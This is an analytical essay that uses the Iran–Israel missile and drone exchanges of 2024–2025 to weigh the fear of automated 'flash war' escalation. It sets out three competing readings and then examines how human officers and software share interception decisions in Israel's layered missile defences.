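# The Iran–Israel missile and drone exchanges of 2024 and 2025 as evidence about escalation and machine-speed war

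## The fear of a flash war, and what happened between Iran and Israel

Iran attacked Israel from Iranian territory for the first time in April 2024, and Israel responded with a strike inside Iran. The two countries attacked each other again in October 2024 and fought a twelve-day war in June 2025. Their conflict, mostly indirect until 2024, dates back to 1982, according to *Iran’s Unprecedented Attack on Israel*, from the United States Institute of Peace's Iran Primer. For most of that time Iran relied on allied militias in Lebanon, Syria, Iraq and Yemen, which let it put pressure on Israel while denying responsibility and keeping the fighting off its own territory.

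Iran attacked Israel directly with missiles and drones. Israel and its partners shot most of them down, partly with interceptors (missiles that destroy other missiles). They relied heavily on software to track the incoming weapons, since a ballistic missile from Iran arrives in about ten minutes. Political leaders chose when to strike, what to hit, and when to stop. Because the exchanges combined fast machines with slower governments, they are relevant to the fear of a flash war, in which automated systems start or widen a war by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene.

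### How a flash war would start

Paul Scharre is the main proponent of this argument. A former US Army Ranger, he led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, and he is now vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He developed the argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and summarized it for a general audience in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). He made it again in October 2025, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast 80,000 Hours.

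The argument begins with the advantage a force gains by reacting faster than its opponent. Militaries therefore have a reason to let machines choose and attack targets, even where officers would rather make the decisions themselves. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster.

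Suppose two rivals both give in to that pressure and post automated forces near each other during a crisis. A sensor on one side glitches, or its software mistakes an exercise for an attack, and a weapon fires. The other side's software detects a real attack and fires back, and the first side's software responds in turn. Neither military could have tested how the two systems would interact, because each keeps its algorithms secret. Officers begin to understand what is happening only after several exchanges, when people are already dead and each government can point to attacks by the other.

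Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, gave times for these steps in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (2020). In his scenario, set in 2040, a sensor glitch leads an autonomous tank on Russia's border with Europe to shoot down an airliner, and the tanks around it advance. NATO's autonomous weapons respond in under ten seconds. Within three minutes hundreds of jets are fighting over cities, and after 22 minutes the tanks are approaching Helsinki, Kyiv and Tbilisi. Leaders can't recall the weapons because jamming has cut their links to them. Sharkey helped found the campaign for a treaty against such weapons, and he wrote the scenario to win support for one.

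He also gives a real but harmless example. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price the same out-of-print book, *The Making of a Fly*. Each program raised its price whenever the other did. The book usually cost about $50, but its price reached $23,698,655.93 within a week, before anyone noticed.

Some versions of the argument do not assume that weapons can kill without human approval. In a piece of fiction by three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange on 17 May 2024. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and afterwards even the leaders who gave the order are not sure what caused the war.

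All of this rests on scenarios and analogies. Scharre himself thinks it may take several decades for war to become too fast for people to keep up with on a large scale. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz reviews the debate over nuclear forces and finds too little evidence for an empirical assessment. He also gives two reasons to expect caution: militaries want weapons that work, and leaders dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate.

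### The comparison with the flash crash

The closest thing to evidence comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. As Scharre recounts, US regulators traced the fall to a single program selling a large block of contracts. Its users had not used the option to make it take account of price and time, so it sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in milliseconds, then interacted with the selling, and prices dropped fast.

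Other researchers have disputed that account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market. Scharre concludes that several causes probably combined and that automated trading, at the very least, made the crash worse.

How the fall ended matters as much for the comparison. The contracts were E-Minis, stock-index futures traded on the Chicago exchange CME. At 2:45:28 that afternoon, an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading in them for five seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and prices steadied and began to recover. The program that had set off the fall kept selling until 2:51, while prices rose. So a five-second pause seems to have been enough to interrupt the feedback, even though the program was still selling.

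US markets now have such breaks, called circuit breakers, at several levels. Under the current rules, listed in the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, all trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, and again if it falls 13 percent, though neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. Trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds. These rules contain flash crashes but don't prevent them. Scharre reports that exchanges tripped more than 1,000 circuit breakers on one day in August 2015.

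An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once because it has authority over all who trade on it. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", and each military has to build its own fail-safes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has suggested that armed forces copy the circuit breaker for their AI systems, but a military that pauses its own weapons has no assurance that the enemy will do the same.

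The analogy is also loose because a trading program has full authority to trade and can complete a trade in milliseconds. A missile has to fly to its target, and an interceptor that hits it over Israel damages nothing in Iran. The comparison fits best where automated forces are close together and have permission to attack.

### In the loop and on the loop

A weapon's autonomy is usually described by a person's place in the decision loop. With a **human in the loop**, the weapon fires only after a person approves. With a **human on the loop**, it fires by itself unless a person stops it. With a **human out of the loop**, nobody can watch the system and step in. US warships carry air defences with a human-on-the-loop mode, which detects and shoots down incoming missiles once the crew switches it on. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had such systems since at least the 1980s because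 some threats arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.

The terms describe the person's role, not how clever the machine is. In Scharre's example, a thermostat in an empty house has its human out of the loop. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a person in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this judgment means broad involvement in how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it.

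A person on the loop can intervene in principle, but first has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to do. Scharre defines *damage potential* as the harm a failing system could do before an operator could correct it. That depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes, so a faster weapon does more damage in the same delay. Even trained people can take a long time to correct a failure. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the decisive faults and the automatic responses to them all came within 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find one badly set valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the other.

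People who argue for keeping humans in the loop usually cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system showed five incoming American nuclear missiles. Petrov had only minutes, but he could draw on knowledge from outside the system. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and that the system was new and probably unreliable. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

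### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and one side may not recognize a threshold that matters greatly to the other. The study distinguishes three ways of crossing a threshold.

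- **Deliberate escalation**: a state knows that it is crossing a line and expects to gain by it, as when Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.
- **Inadvertent escalation**: a state means to do what it does but fails to see that it is crossing the other side's line, as when UN forces advanced into North Korea in 1950 and brought China into the war.
- **Accidental escalation**: nobody intended the act at all, as when German bombers that had strayed off course hit London in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin the next night.

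Each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Threats can deter a government from escalating on purpose, but they do nothing about inadvertent escalation, where the RAND study says the adversary needs to be "enlightened" instead. Preventing accidents requires other measures, such as better equipment and tighter control over who may fire. According to CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), the accidents Cold War policymakers feared were weapon malfunctions, false alarms and officers acting without authority.

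A flash war would begin with an accident and continue inadvertently, with each program doing what its designers intended but no designer intending the result. RAND researchers have criticized the familiar image of an "escalation ladder" because you cannot fall up a ladder, and that criticism applies here. They prefer the image of crossing a steep mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

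### Drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles

Iran used three kinds of weapon against Israel, and they give very different amounts of warning.

The Shahed, the type of drone Iran launched, is a small, slow aircraft that carries explosives and crashes into its target. It can take up to nine hours to reach Israel, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran’s Missile Assault on Israel*. A cruise missile also flies like an aircraft, but much faster, and needs about two hours. A ballistic missile climbs high above the ground on rocket power, then falls towards its target at great speed. The Iran Primer gives the flight time as 12 minutes for Iran's more advanced ballistic missiles, while Fabian's *Israel's Arrow Intercepted Iranian Ballistic Missiles* puts it at around 10. Western Iran is roughly 1,000 kilometres from Israel, so a 12-minute flight means an average speed of about 5,000 kilometres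 an hour.

An attacker who wants to combine drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles in one salvo (a group of weapons launched to arrive close together) has to launch the drones hours before the ballistic missiles, which gives the attack away. CSIS's *The Iran-Israel Air Conflict, One Week In* notes that in April 2024 footage of the drones was on social media hours before they reached Israel. Defenders had time to send up aircraft and shoot at drones and cruise missiles well short of the border, but they shot at the ballistic missiles over Israel itself.

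### The direct attacks of 2024 and 2025

The sequence began when an Israeli air strike on an Iranian diplomatic compound in Damascus, Syria, killed seven Revolutionary Guards officers, including three generals. Iran calls its attacks on Israel "True Promise."

| Date | Who struck | With what | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | Israel, against an Iranian diplomatic compound in Damascus | Aircraft, reportedly two F-35s | To kill Iranian officers meeting Palestinian militia leaders |
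| 13–14 April 2024 | Iran, against Israel (True Promise I) | About 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles | Retaliation for the Damascus strike |
| 19 April 2024 | Israel, against Iran | Reportedly three missiles, fired from outside Iranian airspace | A limited reply to the attack of 13–14 April |
| 1 October 2024 | Iran, against Israel (True Promise II) | At least 180 ballistic missiles | Retaliation for the killing of a Hamas leader, a Hezbollah leader and an Iranian general |
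| 26 October 2024 | Israel, against Iran | Aircraft, aimed at air defences and missile production | Retaliation for the attack of 1 October |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel, against Iran | Aircraft and drones, aimed at nuclear sites, commanders and missile forces | To stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, by Israel's account |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Iran, against Israel (True Promise III) | Ballistic missiles and drones | Retaliation for the Israeli attack |
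| 21–22 June 2025 | United States, against Iran | Bombers and submarine-launched cruise missiles, aimed at three nuclear sites | To destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium |
| 23 June 2025 | Iran, against Al Udeid, a US-operated air base in Qatar | Ballistic missiles | Retaliation for the US strikes |

The row for 19 April is the least certain. Israel did not claim the strike, and Iranian officials at first mentioned only a few small quadcopters. The Iran Primer's later account describes three missiles hitting a radar that protected the Natanz nuclear facility. CSIS dates the strike to 18 April, the date in Washington at the time.

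In April 2024 Iran attacked with a mixture of weapons, most of them slow. In October it fired only ballistic missiles, which cut the warning after launch from hours to minutes. In June 2025 it again sent drones first, followed by missiles. Iran launched at least 100 drones after the opening Israeli raids, and none reached Israel, according to The Week's *How long will it take for Iranian ballistic missiles and drones* (2025).

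The April and October 2024 exchanges each ended after one attack and the reply to it. June 2025 was a war of many exchanges, though The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's historic attack on Iran* treats it as the end of a 14-month build-up that began with the April exchange. A larger war began on 28 February 2026.

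## Three readings of the exchanges

None of the attacks of 2024 and 2025 set off a flash war. One explanation is that political leaders kept control of how far the fighting went (the control reading). Another is that missile defence and luck were much of the reason (the interception reading). A third is that the exchanges could not have set off a flash war, because the machines that acted in seconds were used only for defence (the no-test reading).

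### The control reading

Michael Eisenstadt, who directs military and security studies at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a US think tank, has written the fullest version of this reading. He stated it after the June 2025 war in the Washington Institute's *Iran’s Retaliation*. Eisenstadt (2026), in *Deterrence and Escalation Dynamics with Iran*, then extended it to four decades of conflict. Applied to fast weapons, the argument goes like this:

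1. Iran's leaders want above all to avoid another major conventional war, and they have developed ways of using force without starting one.
2. Israel and the United States also spent decades avoiding war with Iran. When war came in June 2025, Israel chose it, in coordination with the United States.
3. All three governments kept even that war limited in intensity, scope and duration.
4. So people decided when the fighting grew and when it stopped, although they fought with missiles that arrive in minutes.
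5. Fast weapons therefore do not by themselves produce fast escalation.

The last step goes beyond Eisenstadt, whose subject is deterrence rather than automation. He disputes the common fear that any clash with Iran would grow into an "all-out" war. He thinks this fear comes from histories of the First World War and Cold War nuclear strategy, and fits Iran badly. Even in June 2025, Iran and Israel fought almost entirely from a distance, with no ground or naval combat.

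He traces Iran's caution to its eight-year war with Iraq, which ended in 1988. Since then, Iran has relied on militias, spread its attacks over time and place, and often backed down when an opponent responded forcefully. In September 2019 it attacked Saudi oil facilities with drones and cruise missiles, halving the kingdom's output for several weeks. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei reportedly approved the attack on condition that it killed no civilians or Americans. In April 2024 the commander of the Revolutionary Guards promised to answer any future attack in kind, but when Israel bombed Iranian air-defence radars that October, Iran produced more highly enriched uranium instead of striking back.

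Other analysts reached similar conclusions from the April 2024 exchange alone. Chatham House's *Iran's attack on Israel was not the failure many claim* (2024) argued that Iran wanted to restore deterrence rather than hurt Israel badly, since it gave warning of the attack and kept Hezbollah, its Lebanese ally, out of it. While the drones were still in the air, Iran's mission to the United Nations said the matter could be "deemed concluded" (The Washington Times, 2024). The CNAS article on accidental war cited the exchange as an example of two governments stepping back, and argued that truly inadvertent wars are rare.

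Eisenstadt separates accidents from miscalculation. He accepts that miscalculation causes wars, and thinks the June 2025 war happened because Iran wrongly believed it could keep stockpiling enriched uranium without being attacked. He finds much less evidence of accidents. Since the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, he counts only two chance events that set off serious escalation, both between Israel and Hezbollah. In July 2024 a Hezbollah rocket killed 12 children in the Golan Heights, and Israel killed Hezbollah's military chief in response. In September 2024 Israel blew up pagers it had secretly rigged, apparently because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover them. Chance affected only the timing, since Israel already planned to attack Hezbollah.

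On the control reading, governments choose how far to escalate, so a large war does not count against it if a government chose that war. Eisenstadt, who published in February 2026, the month the larger war began, expected war to come when one side decided that low-level conflict no longer served its interests.

He excludes nuclear war from his claim that wars do not start by accident, because leaders would have only minutes to decide and would fear losing their weapons to a first strike. Iran's conventional missiles also arrive in minutes, but Israel could absorb a salvo and decide on its reply days later. The control reading therefore depends on leaders having time to decide, which by definition they lack in a flash war.

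### The interception reading

Carter and Kagan, in *Iran’s Attempt to Hit Israel with a Russian-Style Strike Package Failed...for Now*, made this case in April 2024 for the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, and the American Enterprise Institute's Critical Threats Project. They described the attack as "designed to succeed, not to fail". Combined with what others wrote about Israel's response, their argument becomes:

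1. Iran meant its April 2024 attack to do significant damage.
2. It did little, because Israel and its partners shot down nearly everything and the few missiles that got through came down in and around an air base rather than in a city.
3. Israel could afford a small reply because it had suffered so little.
4. Iran learned from the failure, and in October it fired a salvo that was harder to stop.
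5. So the leaders' control looks firmer than it was, and a slightly different night could have led to a much larger war.

White House spokesman John Kirby also said that Iran clearly intended "significant destruction and casualties", according to The Washington Times. Kasapoğlu's *Iran-Israel Update*, for the Hudson Institute, called it "dangerously misleading" to describe the attack as symbolic. *Operation “True Promise”* (2024), from the BESA Center, an Israeli research centre, likewise rejected the idea that Iran was making a minor gesture to save face.

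The third premise, about Israel, is harder to establish because it concerns a reply that Israel never had to consider. CSIS wrote in April 2024 that missile defence reduces the pressure on policymakers to respond immediately or excessively. A speaker in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *A Historic Watershed Moment for Missile Defense Transcript* (2024) went further and said that the defence gave leaders time to think and "prevented a war". The alliance promotes missile defence, and its speaker was celebrating in the week of the attack.

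Luck could have mattered even if Iran didn't want to do much harm. *Pulling Punches*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that Iran wanted a spectacle with minimal damage and aimed away from Israeli cities. It still called Iran's leaders "deeply reckless", because one missile or drone hitting a crowded area could have completely changed Israel's response. There was a precedent in January 2020, when Iran fired missiles at US forces at Al-Asad air base in Iraq after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Early reports credited Iran with deliberately sparing American lives, but CSIS points out that more than 100 US troops suffered brain injuries and calls it a miracle that nobody died.

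Carter and Kagan believe Iran was trying to keep the damage below the level that would bring a massive Israeli response. But Iran could not control how many of its missiles would land. Carter and Kagan think it expected Israel to intercept a larger share of ballistic missiles than Ukraine's 16 percent, but not more than 90 percent. If all 120 missiles had flown properly, about 100 would have got through at the lower rate and 12 at the higher. Because the result was so uncertain, Iran's plan depended on Israel's restraint as well as its own.

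They also predicted that Iran would improve. Kasapoğlu concluded that the all-ballistic salvo of October saturated and partly evaded Israel's defences, and that public shelters and hardened bases did much to protect people and equipment.

Interception made each attack less harmful, but it may also have made the next one more likely. Eisenstadt argues that relying on defences lets Iran judge its risks more precisely and use only weapons it can spare.

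### The no-test reading

No author appears to have applied the flash-war argument to the exchanges of 2024 and 2025. The no-test reading is therefore an inference from the argument's own premises:

1. A flash war needs automated systems on both sides that can attack, with each side's attacks triggering the other's.
2. In these exchanges the fast, automated work was interception. Political leaders chose when to attack the other country.
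3. Shooting down a missile over Israel gives Iranian forces nothing to retaliate against.
4. The feedback that drives a flash war was therefore missing, and the absence of a flash war is not evidence against the argument.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that if several nations automated their "defense systems", an error could trigger a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks. Despite the word "defense", the passage is about automated retaliation, since a spiral of attacks needs weapons that attack. If it were about missile-defence batteries, the fighting between Iran and Israel would count against the warning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the danger more clearly, as AI systems on different sides engaging each other in combat and setting off feedback loops.

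Scharre makes a similar distinction. He told 80,000 Hours that automated air defence is a "very narrow domain" of machine control over warfare. He worries that this domain could grow until both sides have thousands of drones reacting to each other along a whole front. Distance also matters. At long range, Israel gained little by retaliating within seconds, because that could not stop missiles already in flight and it could still strike back later. Two sides with drone swarms facing each other across a border might not be able to wait.

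This reading has two difficulties. The first is that a defensive weapon can do harm by hitting the wrong target. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and Eisenstadt lists this among the clashes that did not lead to a wider war. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that errors with automated systems can cause escalation when the other side takes them for deliberate acts. The second difficulty, also raised in that paper, is that drones create a moral hazard, meaning they make risky actions easier to choose. Both problems can arise without two automated forces reacting to each other, so the exchanges could still be evidence about them.

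The other difficulty is that leaders themselves order the attacks in the scenario by Price and colleagues. If a flash war can happen that way, leaders' approval of each attack on Iran or Israel is not enough reason to dismiss the episodes. It also matters how long the leaders had to decide and whether they understood what was happening.

The closest published work is about how machine speed affects one side's own decisions. RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* (2026), by Burak Oktenli, praises the US raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 because planners had settled the targets and weapons well before the bombers took off. He contrasts it with the US campaign of 2026, which used AI to speed up targeting and hit more than 1,000 targets in its first day. Fair Observer's *The Velocity of Violence* (2026) argues that technology outpaced commanders in the 2026 war, making escalation harder to control.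 Both are about people losing time to think, which could help cause a flash war, but neither describes two automated forces provoking each other.

### Which readings can be true together

The control and no-test readings can both be true, since leaders may have kept control partly because no machine could order a counterattack before they had met. But accepting both weakens the last step of the control reading. The exchanges would then show only that fast *defences* do not by themselves produce fast escalation, and not what fast attacking weapons might do.

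The interception and no-test readings are also compatible. If a missile had killed hundreds of people in Tel Aviv and Israel had responded with a major air campaign, luck would have mattered enormously. But Israeli leaders would still have chosen the campaign, so it would not have been a flash war.

The main disagreement is between the control and interception readings, and it is narrower than the headlines of April 2024 suggested. Eisenstadt agrees that the attack was not symbolic. He writes in the Washington Institute article that a few dozen weapons would have been enough for a show, and that Iran sent 300 so that some would get through. Carter and Kagan agree that Iran tried to stay below a threshold. The dispute is partly about the word "control", since leaders can control their decisions without controlling the results, and partly about what Israel would have done if more missiles had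 landed. CSIS accepts part of each reading, arguing that countries "do not just stumble into war" but that leaders who choose to escalate create pressures they cannot easily undo.

Five questions of fact divide the readings:

1. **Who decides during an interception?** The answer shows how much of the fighting people had handed to machines, even within defence.
2. **What limited Iran's fire in 2024?** Evidence that Iran held back supports the control reading, while evidence that it tried and failed to do more damage supports the interception reading.
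3. **What did leaders do with their time?** Israel took five days to answer the April attack and 25 to answer the one in October. The control reading is stronger if leaders used those days to deliberate and to signal their limits.
4. **Did control hold in June 2025 and after?** Attacks then followed each other much more closely, and a reading based only on 2024 could miss what happens when the pauses shrink.
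5. **Which conditions for a flash war were present?** The no-test reading fails if either side had automated its attacks, or if leaders were approving them too quickly to understand them.

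## Who decides during an interception: the machine or the operator?

Software and people share the decision. In Israel's missile defences, software tracks each incoming missile, predicts where it will land, and recommends whether to fire an interceptor and which kind. An officer can follow the recommendation, reject it, or order a launch the software advised against.

The fullest public account comes from Moshe Patel, a retired air force colonel who runs the Israel Missile Defense Organization, the defence ministry body that develops the country's interceptors. He described the arrangement in CSIS's *Missile Defense in Israel* (2023), an interview from eleven months before Iran's first direct attack, and again three months after the attack in CSIS's *Israel's Missile Defense Engagements Since October 7th* (2024). Critics accept that officers have this power but doubt that they can use it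 well in the seconds available.

### One missile, from launch to interception

Suppose Iran fires one ballistic missile at Tel Aviv that will arrive in about ten minutes. Radar must first detect it. Israel's long-range radars belong to the Green Pine family. Some radars guide a particular battery's interceptors, while others only feed a national network shared by all the defences. American radars can also supply data. In tests in Alaska, Patel's organization made three successful Arrow 3 interceptions using only a US radar.

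People influence detection mostly in advance. Colonel L., chief of staff of Israel's air defence systems, told The Jerusalem Post in March 2026 that the work starts with deciding where to put the radars and how to angle them. Arrow crews also include an officer who manages the sensors. Israel National News interviewed one of these officers, a lieutenant, during the 2026 war.

Algorithms then turn the radar's raw measurements into a track. According to Ynet, an Israeli Air Force software unit called Ofek has built two systems for this, one showing every aircraft over or near Israel and the other showing ballistic threats. Crews still have to judge what they see. In *Trigger fingers*, a set of Ynet interviews from 2017, three young officers described interceptions they had ordered. Lieutenant Dima Kisilov, who had used Iron Dome against four rockets heading for Eilat, said the system picks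 up birds and clouds as well as rockets. A ballistic missile from Iran is easier to recognize because very little else flies so high or so fast.

Once its engine burns out, a ballistic missile follows a predictable curve, so the software can estimate where it will land. If that is sea or desert, Israel lets it fall. Patel gave the example of fighting in May 2023, when militants in Gaza fired almost 1,500 rockets. At least a quarter landed inside Gaza, and Israel fired no interceptors at those. People decide beforehand which places to protect. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences in 2017, told Ynet that in a large war he would prioritise dense cities and important assets over open areas. Missiles that can steer are harder to ignore safely, because their landing point can change.

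If the missile threatens a protected place, the next choice is which interceptor to use. Israel has a layered defence, with several systems covering different ranges and heights so that one can intercept what another misses. US forces add two more systems.

| System | Who operates it | Where it intercepts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow 3 | Israel | Above the atmosphere | Long-range ballistic missiles |
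| SM-3 | US Navy, from ships with the Aegis combat system | Above the atmosphere | Ballistic missiles |
| THAAD | US Army | High in the atmosphere and just above it | Ballistic missiles near the end of their flight |
| Arrow 2 | Israel | High in the atmosphere and just above it | Ballistic missiles |
| David's Sling | Israel | Within the atmosphere | Shorter-range missiles, cruise missiles and missiles that manoeuvre |
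| Iron Dome | Israel | At low altitude | Short-range rockets, and some drones and cruise missiles |

Defenders generally use the cheapest interceptor that can stop the target. Each Israeli system has its own control centre, so that an enemy can't disable them all at once, and the centres have to coordinate which of them will fire. Patel said this coordination is automatic, although an operator can intervene. American and Israeli crews also coordinate by voice, for example when one crew offers to take a target so that the other can save its interceptors.

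The choice of defence layer can affect whether people die. Early in the 2026 war, an Iranian missile hit a building in Beit Shemesh and killed nine people. According to Ynet (2026), senior officials later said that the air force had not fired an Arrow interceptor at the missile, although an Arrow would have had a significantly better chance of stopping it than the interceptor used.

Next, the software recommends firing or holding fire. According to Patel, an Iron Dome officer can launch even if the software gives an interception only a 50 percent chance, or refuse to launch even if it predicts certain success. The officer can also add an interceptor from a higher layer, such as David's Sling, when the software calculates that Iron Dome is sufficient. Iron Dome's designers first thought a person would have no time to intervene. Most of these officers have only recently left high school, and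 Patel said they need to be very skilled to react to a recommendation so quickly.

Second Lieutenant Chen Shaked had to decide whether to launch an interceptor in March 2017, when his Arrow battery detected a missile coming from Syria. He was barely 20 and had been at the battery for six weeks. His team was ready 14 seconds after he called it in, and he ordered the launch. "By the time I take this upstairs, the missile could hit," he told Ynet. The former prime minister Ehud Barak called the interception unnecessary, but the army found it justified. In 2014, Lieutenant Ron Shavit faced a slower target, a drone from Gaza, and had time to radio the commander of the air force before firing a Patriot missile at it.

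Shaked made his decision alone. During the June 2025 war, headquarters staff, technicians and crews handled every launch together in the Arrow unit's interception management centre, according to The Jerusalem Post.

An Arrow 3 would meet the missile in space. An officer quoted on the website of IAI, Arrow's manufacturer, describes the tension in the control centre until an "Alpha" signal indicates a hit. If the interceptor misses, there may be time for another shot lower down. Engineers call this shoot-look-shoot, and Patel said Israel developed Arrow 3 partly to make it possible. This approach reduces the share of incoming weapons that get past the defences. Debris from a hit high above makes the second decision harder because it falls into the area that the lower systems defend. An officer who doesn't want to wait for the result can ask for a second interceptor straight away.

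People can change much more between salvos than during one. Colonel L. said that 25 engineers are on duty in the air force's bunker at any time, and that they study every volley, including successful interceptions. The analysis took days during the June 2025 war but minutes by March 2026, so engineers could use lessons from one volley to adjust the defences for the next.

### What happens if the officer does nothing

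Patel does not make clear in his accounts whether an interceptor launches if the officer neither approves nor objects. In 2024 he said that operators "approve what has a need to be approved" and otherwise intervene where necessary. This suggests that the defences keep a human in the loop for some launches and on the loop for others.

The officers interviewed in 2017 all described pressing the button themselves, and Kisilov said "there's no such thing as auto-pilot". But he faced only four rockets, and the other two officers faced one target each. The article also celebrated their success, so it is a poor source on how often crews simply follow the software.

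Bode and Watts (2021) found in *Meaning-less Human Control* that Arrow and Aegis, the system on US warships that fires the SM-3, can run in automatic mode in certain circumstances. They also list THAAD among the ballistic missile defences with some degree of automation. The mode an American crew uses when defending Israel depends on its rules of engagement, the orders governing when it may fire. Bode and Watts caution that such rules are opaque and change constantly, and that a crew may never use its system's automatic mode.

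### Ninety missiles in one wave

One missile leaves an officer some time to think. A large salvo leaves much less, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose Iran launches 90 missiles together, half the number it fired in October 2024, and each takes ten minutes to arrive. Assume that tracking and prediction take up the first three minutes, and that the last useful interceptor has to leave two minutes before impact. That leaves an engagement window of five minutes, or 300 seconds. If one officer considered every missile separately, each would get

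300 ÷ 90 ≈ 3.3 seconds.

More generally, if *k* officers divide *N* missiles equally, the window for each missile lasts *W* seconds, and Iran spreads its launches over *S* seconds, the average time per missile is *k*(*W* + *S*) ÷ *N*. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|
| One officer, all 90 missiles launched together | 3.3 |
| One officer, launches spread over five minutes | 6.7 |
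| Three officers, all launched together | 10 |
| Three officers, with the software ruling out 30 missiles that will land in empty areas | 15 |
| One officer, with half the missiles needing a decision on a second shot | 2.2 |

The April 2024 attack falls within this range. Patel counted 120 ballistic missiles and said the attack lasted about 20 minutes, which would have given a single officer ten seconds per missile. The real crews had more time because several control centres and US forces shared the work, but they also had to deal with drones and cruise missiles.

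In three seconds, an operator can notice that something looks wrong and press a button, but can't investigate. Kisilov's crew spent 14 seconds on four rockets, an average of 3.5 seconds each, but they decided about the whole barrage at once. An officer facing 90 missiles would probably also treat them as a group, letting the software handle most of them and concentrating on the few that seem unusual.

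Patel's description of April 2024 is consistent with this. He said that operators changed the system's recommendations "in a lot of cases" and that this improved the results, which would mean they did more than watch. But he gave no number and didn't say whether the changes concerned ballistic missiles or the much slower drones. He also runs the organization that develops these systems, so he has an interest in showing that they and their crews performed well.

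### Why critics call the control nominal

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defences has become meaningless in some situations. They studied 28 systems that at least 60 states have used, ranging from ships' guns to Arrow, Iron Dome and THAAD. They consider control meaningful only if the operator understands how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, knows enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choices instead of trusting them too much.

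Bode and Watts think speed undermines all of this. Many short-range systems in automatic mode can fire about six seconds after detecting a target. Even where the rules require a person to approve each shot, that pace leaves the operator little more than a brief chance to object. They add that each upgrade has shifted tasks from the operator to the machine, and that governments have come to regard this as normal without ever openly debating it. They want a treaty that requires meaningful human control at the moment a weapon is used.

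Bode and Watts's evidence applies less directly to Arrow than to a ship's gun. The six-second figure comes from weapons that shoot at missiles within about 15 kilometres, while an Arrow crew may have minutes if it faces a single missile. Bode and Watts also relied on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and describe their catalogue as indicative. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which also wants a treaty, wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful control, because it works within tight limits, targets munitions rather than people, and lets a person override it. Bode and Watts reject that judgment, and the illustrative salvo partly supports them, since a large enough attack cuts an Arrow officer's time from minutes to seconds.

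John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, came to similar doubts after more than 35 years of work on the Patriot air defence system. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that the system has two modes. The semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, while the automatic mode puts the operator on the loop, with few chances to influence what the system does.

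The US Army had expected crews to supervise the automatic mode, which Hawley says people do badly. They lose concentration when nothing happens for hours, and a long run of successes makes them stop checking. When something goes wrong, they need time to work out what the machine has been doing. An American general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

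Israeli crews may be better placed than Patriot crews were. By Patel's account, they can change individual engagements, which Patriot's automatic mode made difficult, and Iron Dome crews have extensive combat experience. Arrow crews had much less before 2024. Arrow first intercepted a ballistic missile in combat on 31 October 2023, and until then its crews had practised mainly in simulations. Before the April 2024 attack, each shift trained for several different scenarios. Patel later showed American colleagues slides of an exercise held a few weeks before the attack because the two were so similar.

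Yet Hawley does not want people to approve every shot. He thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a mass ballistic missile attack, which would overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement. Iran's salvos are the kind of attack he describes. Operators could also do harm by trusting the machine too little and holding it back.

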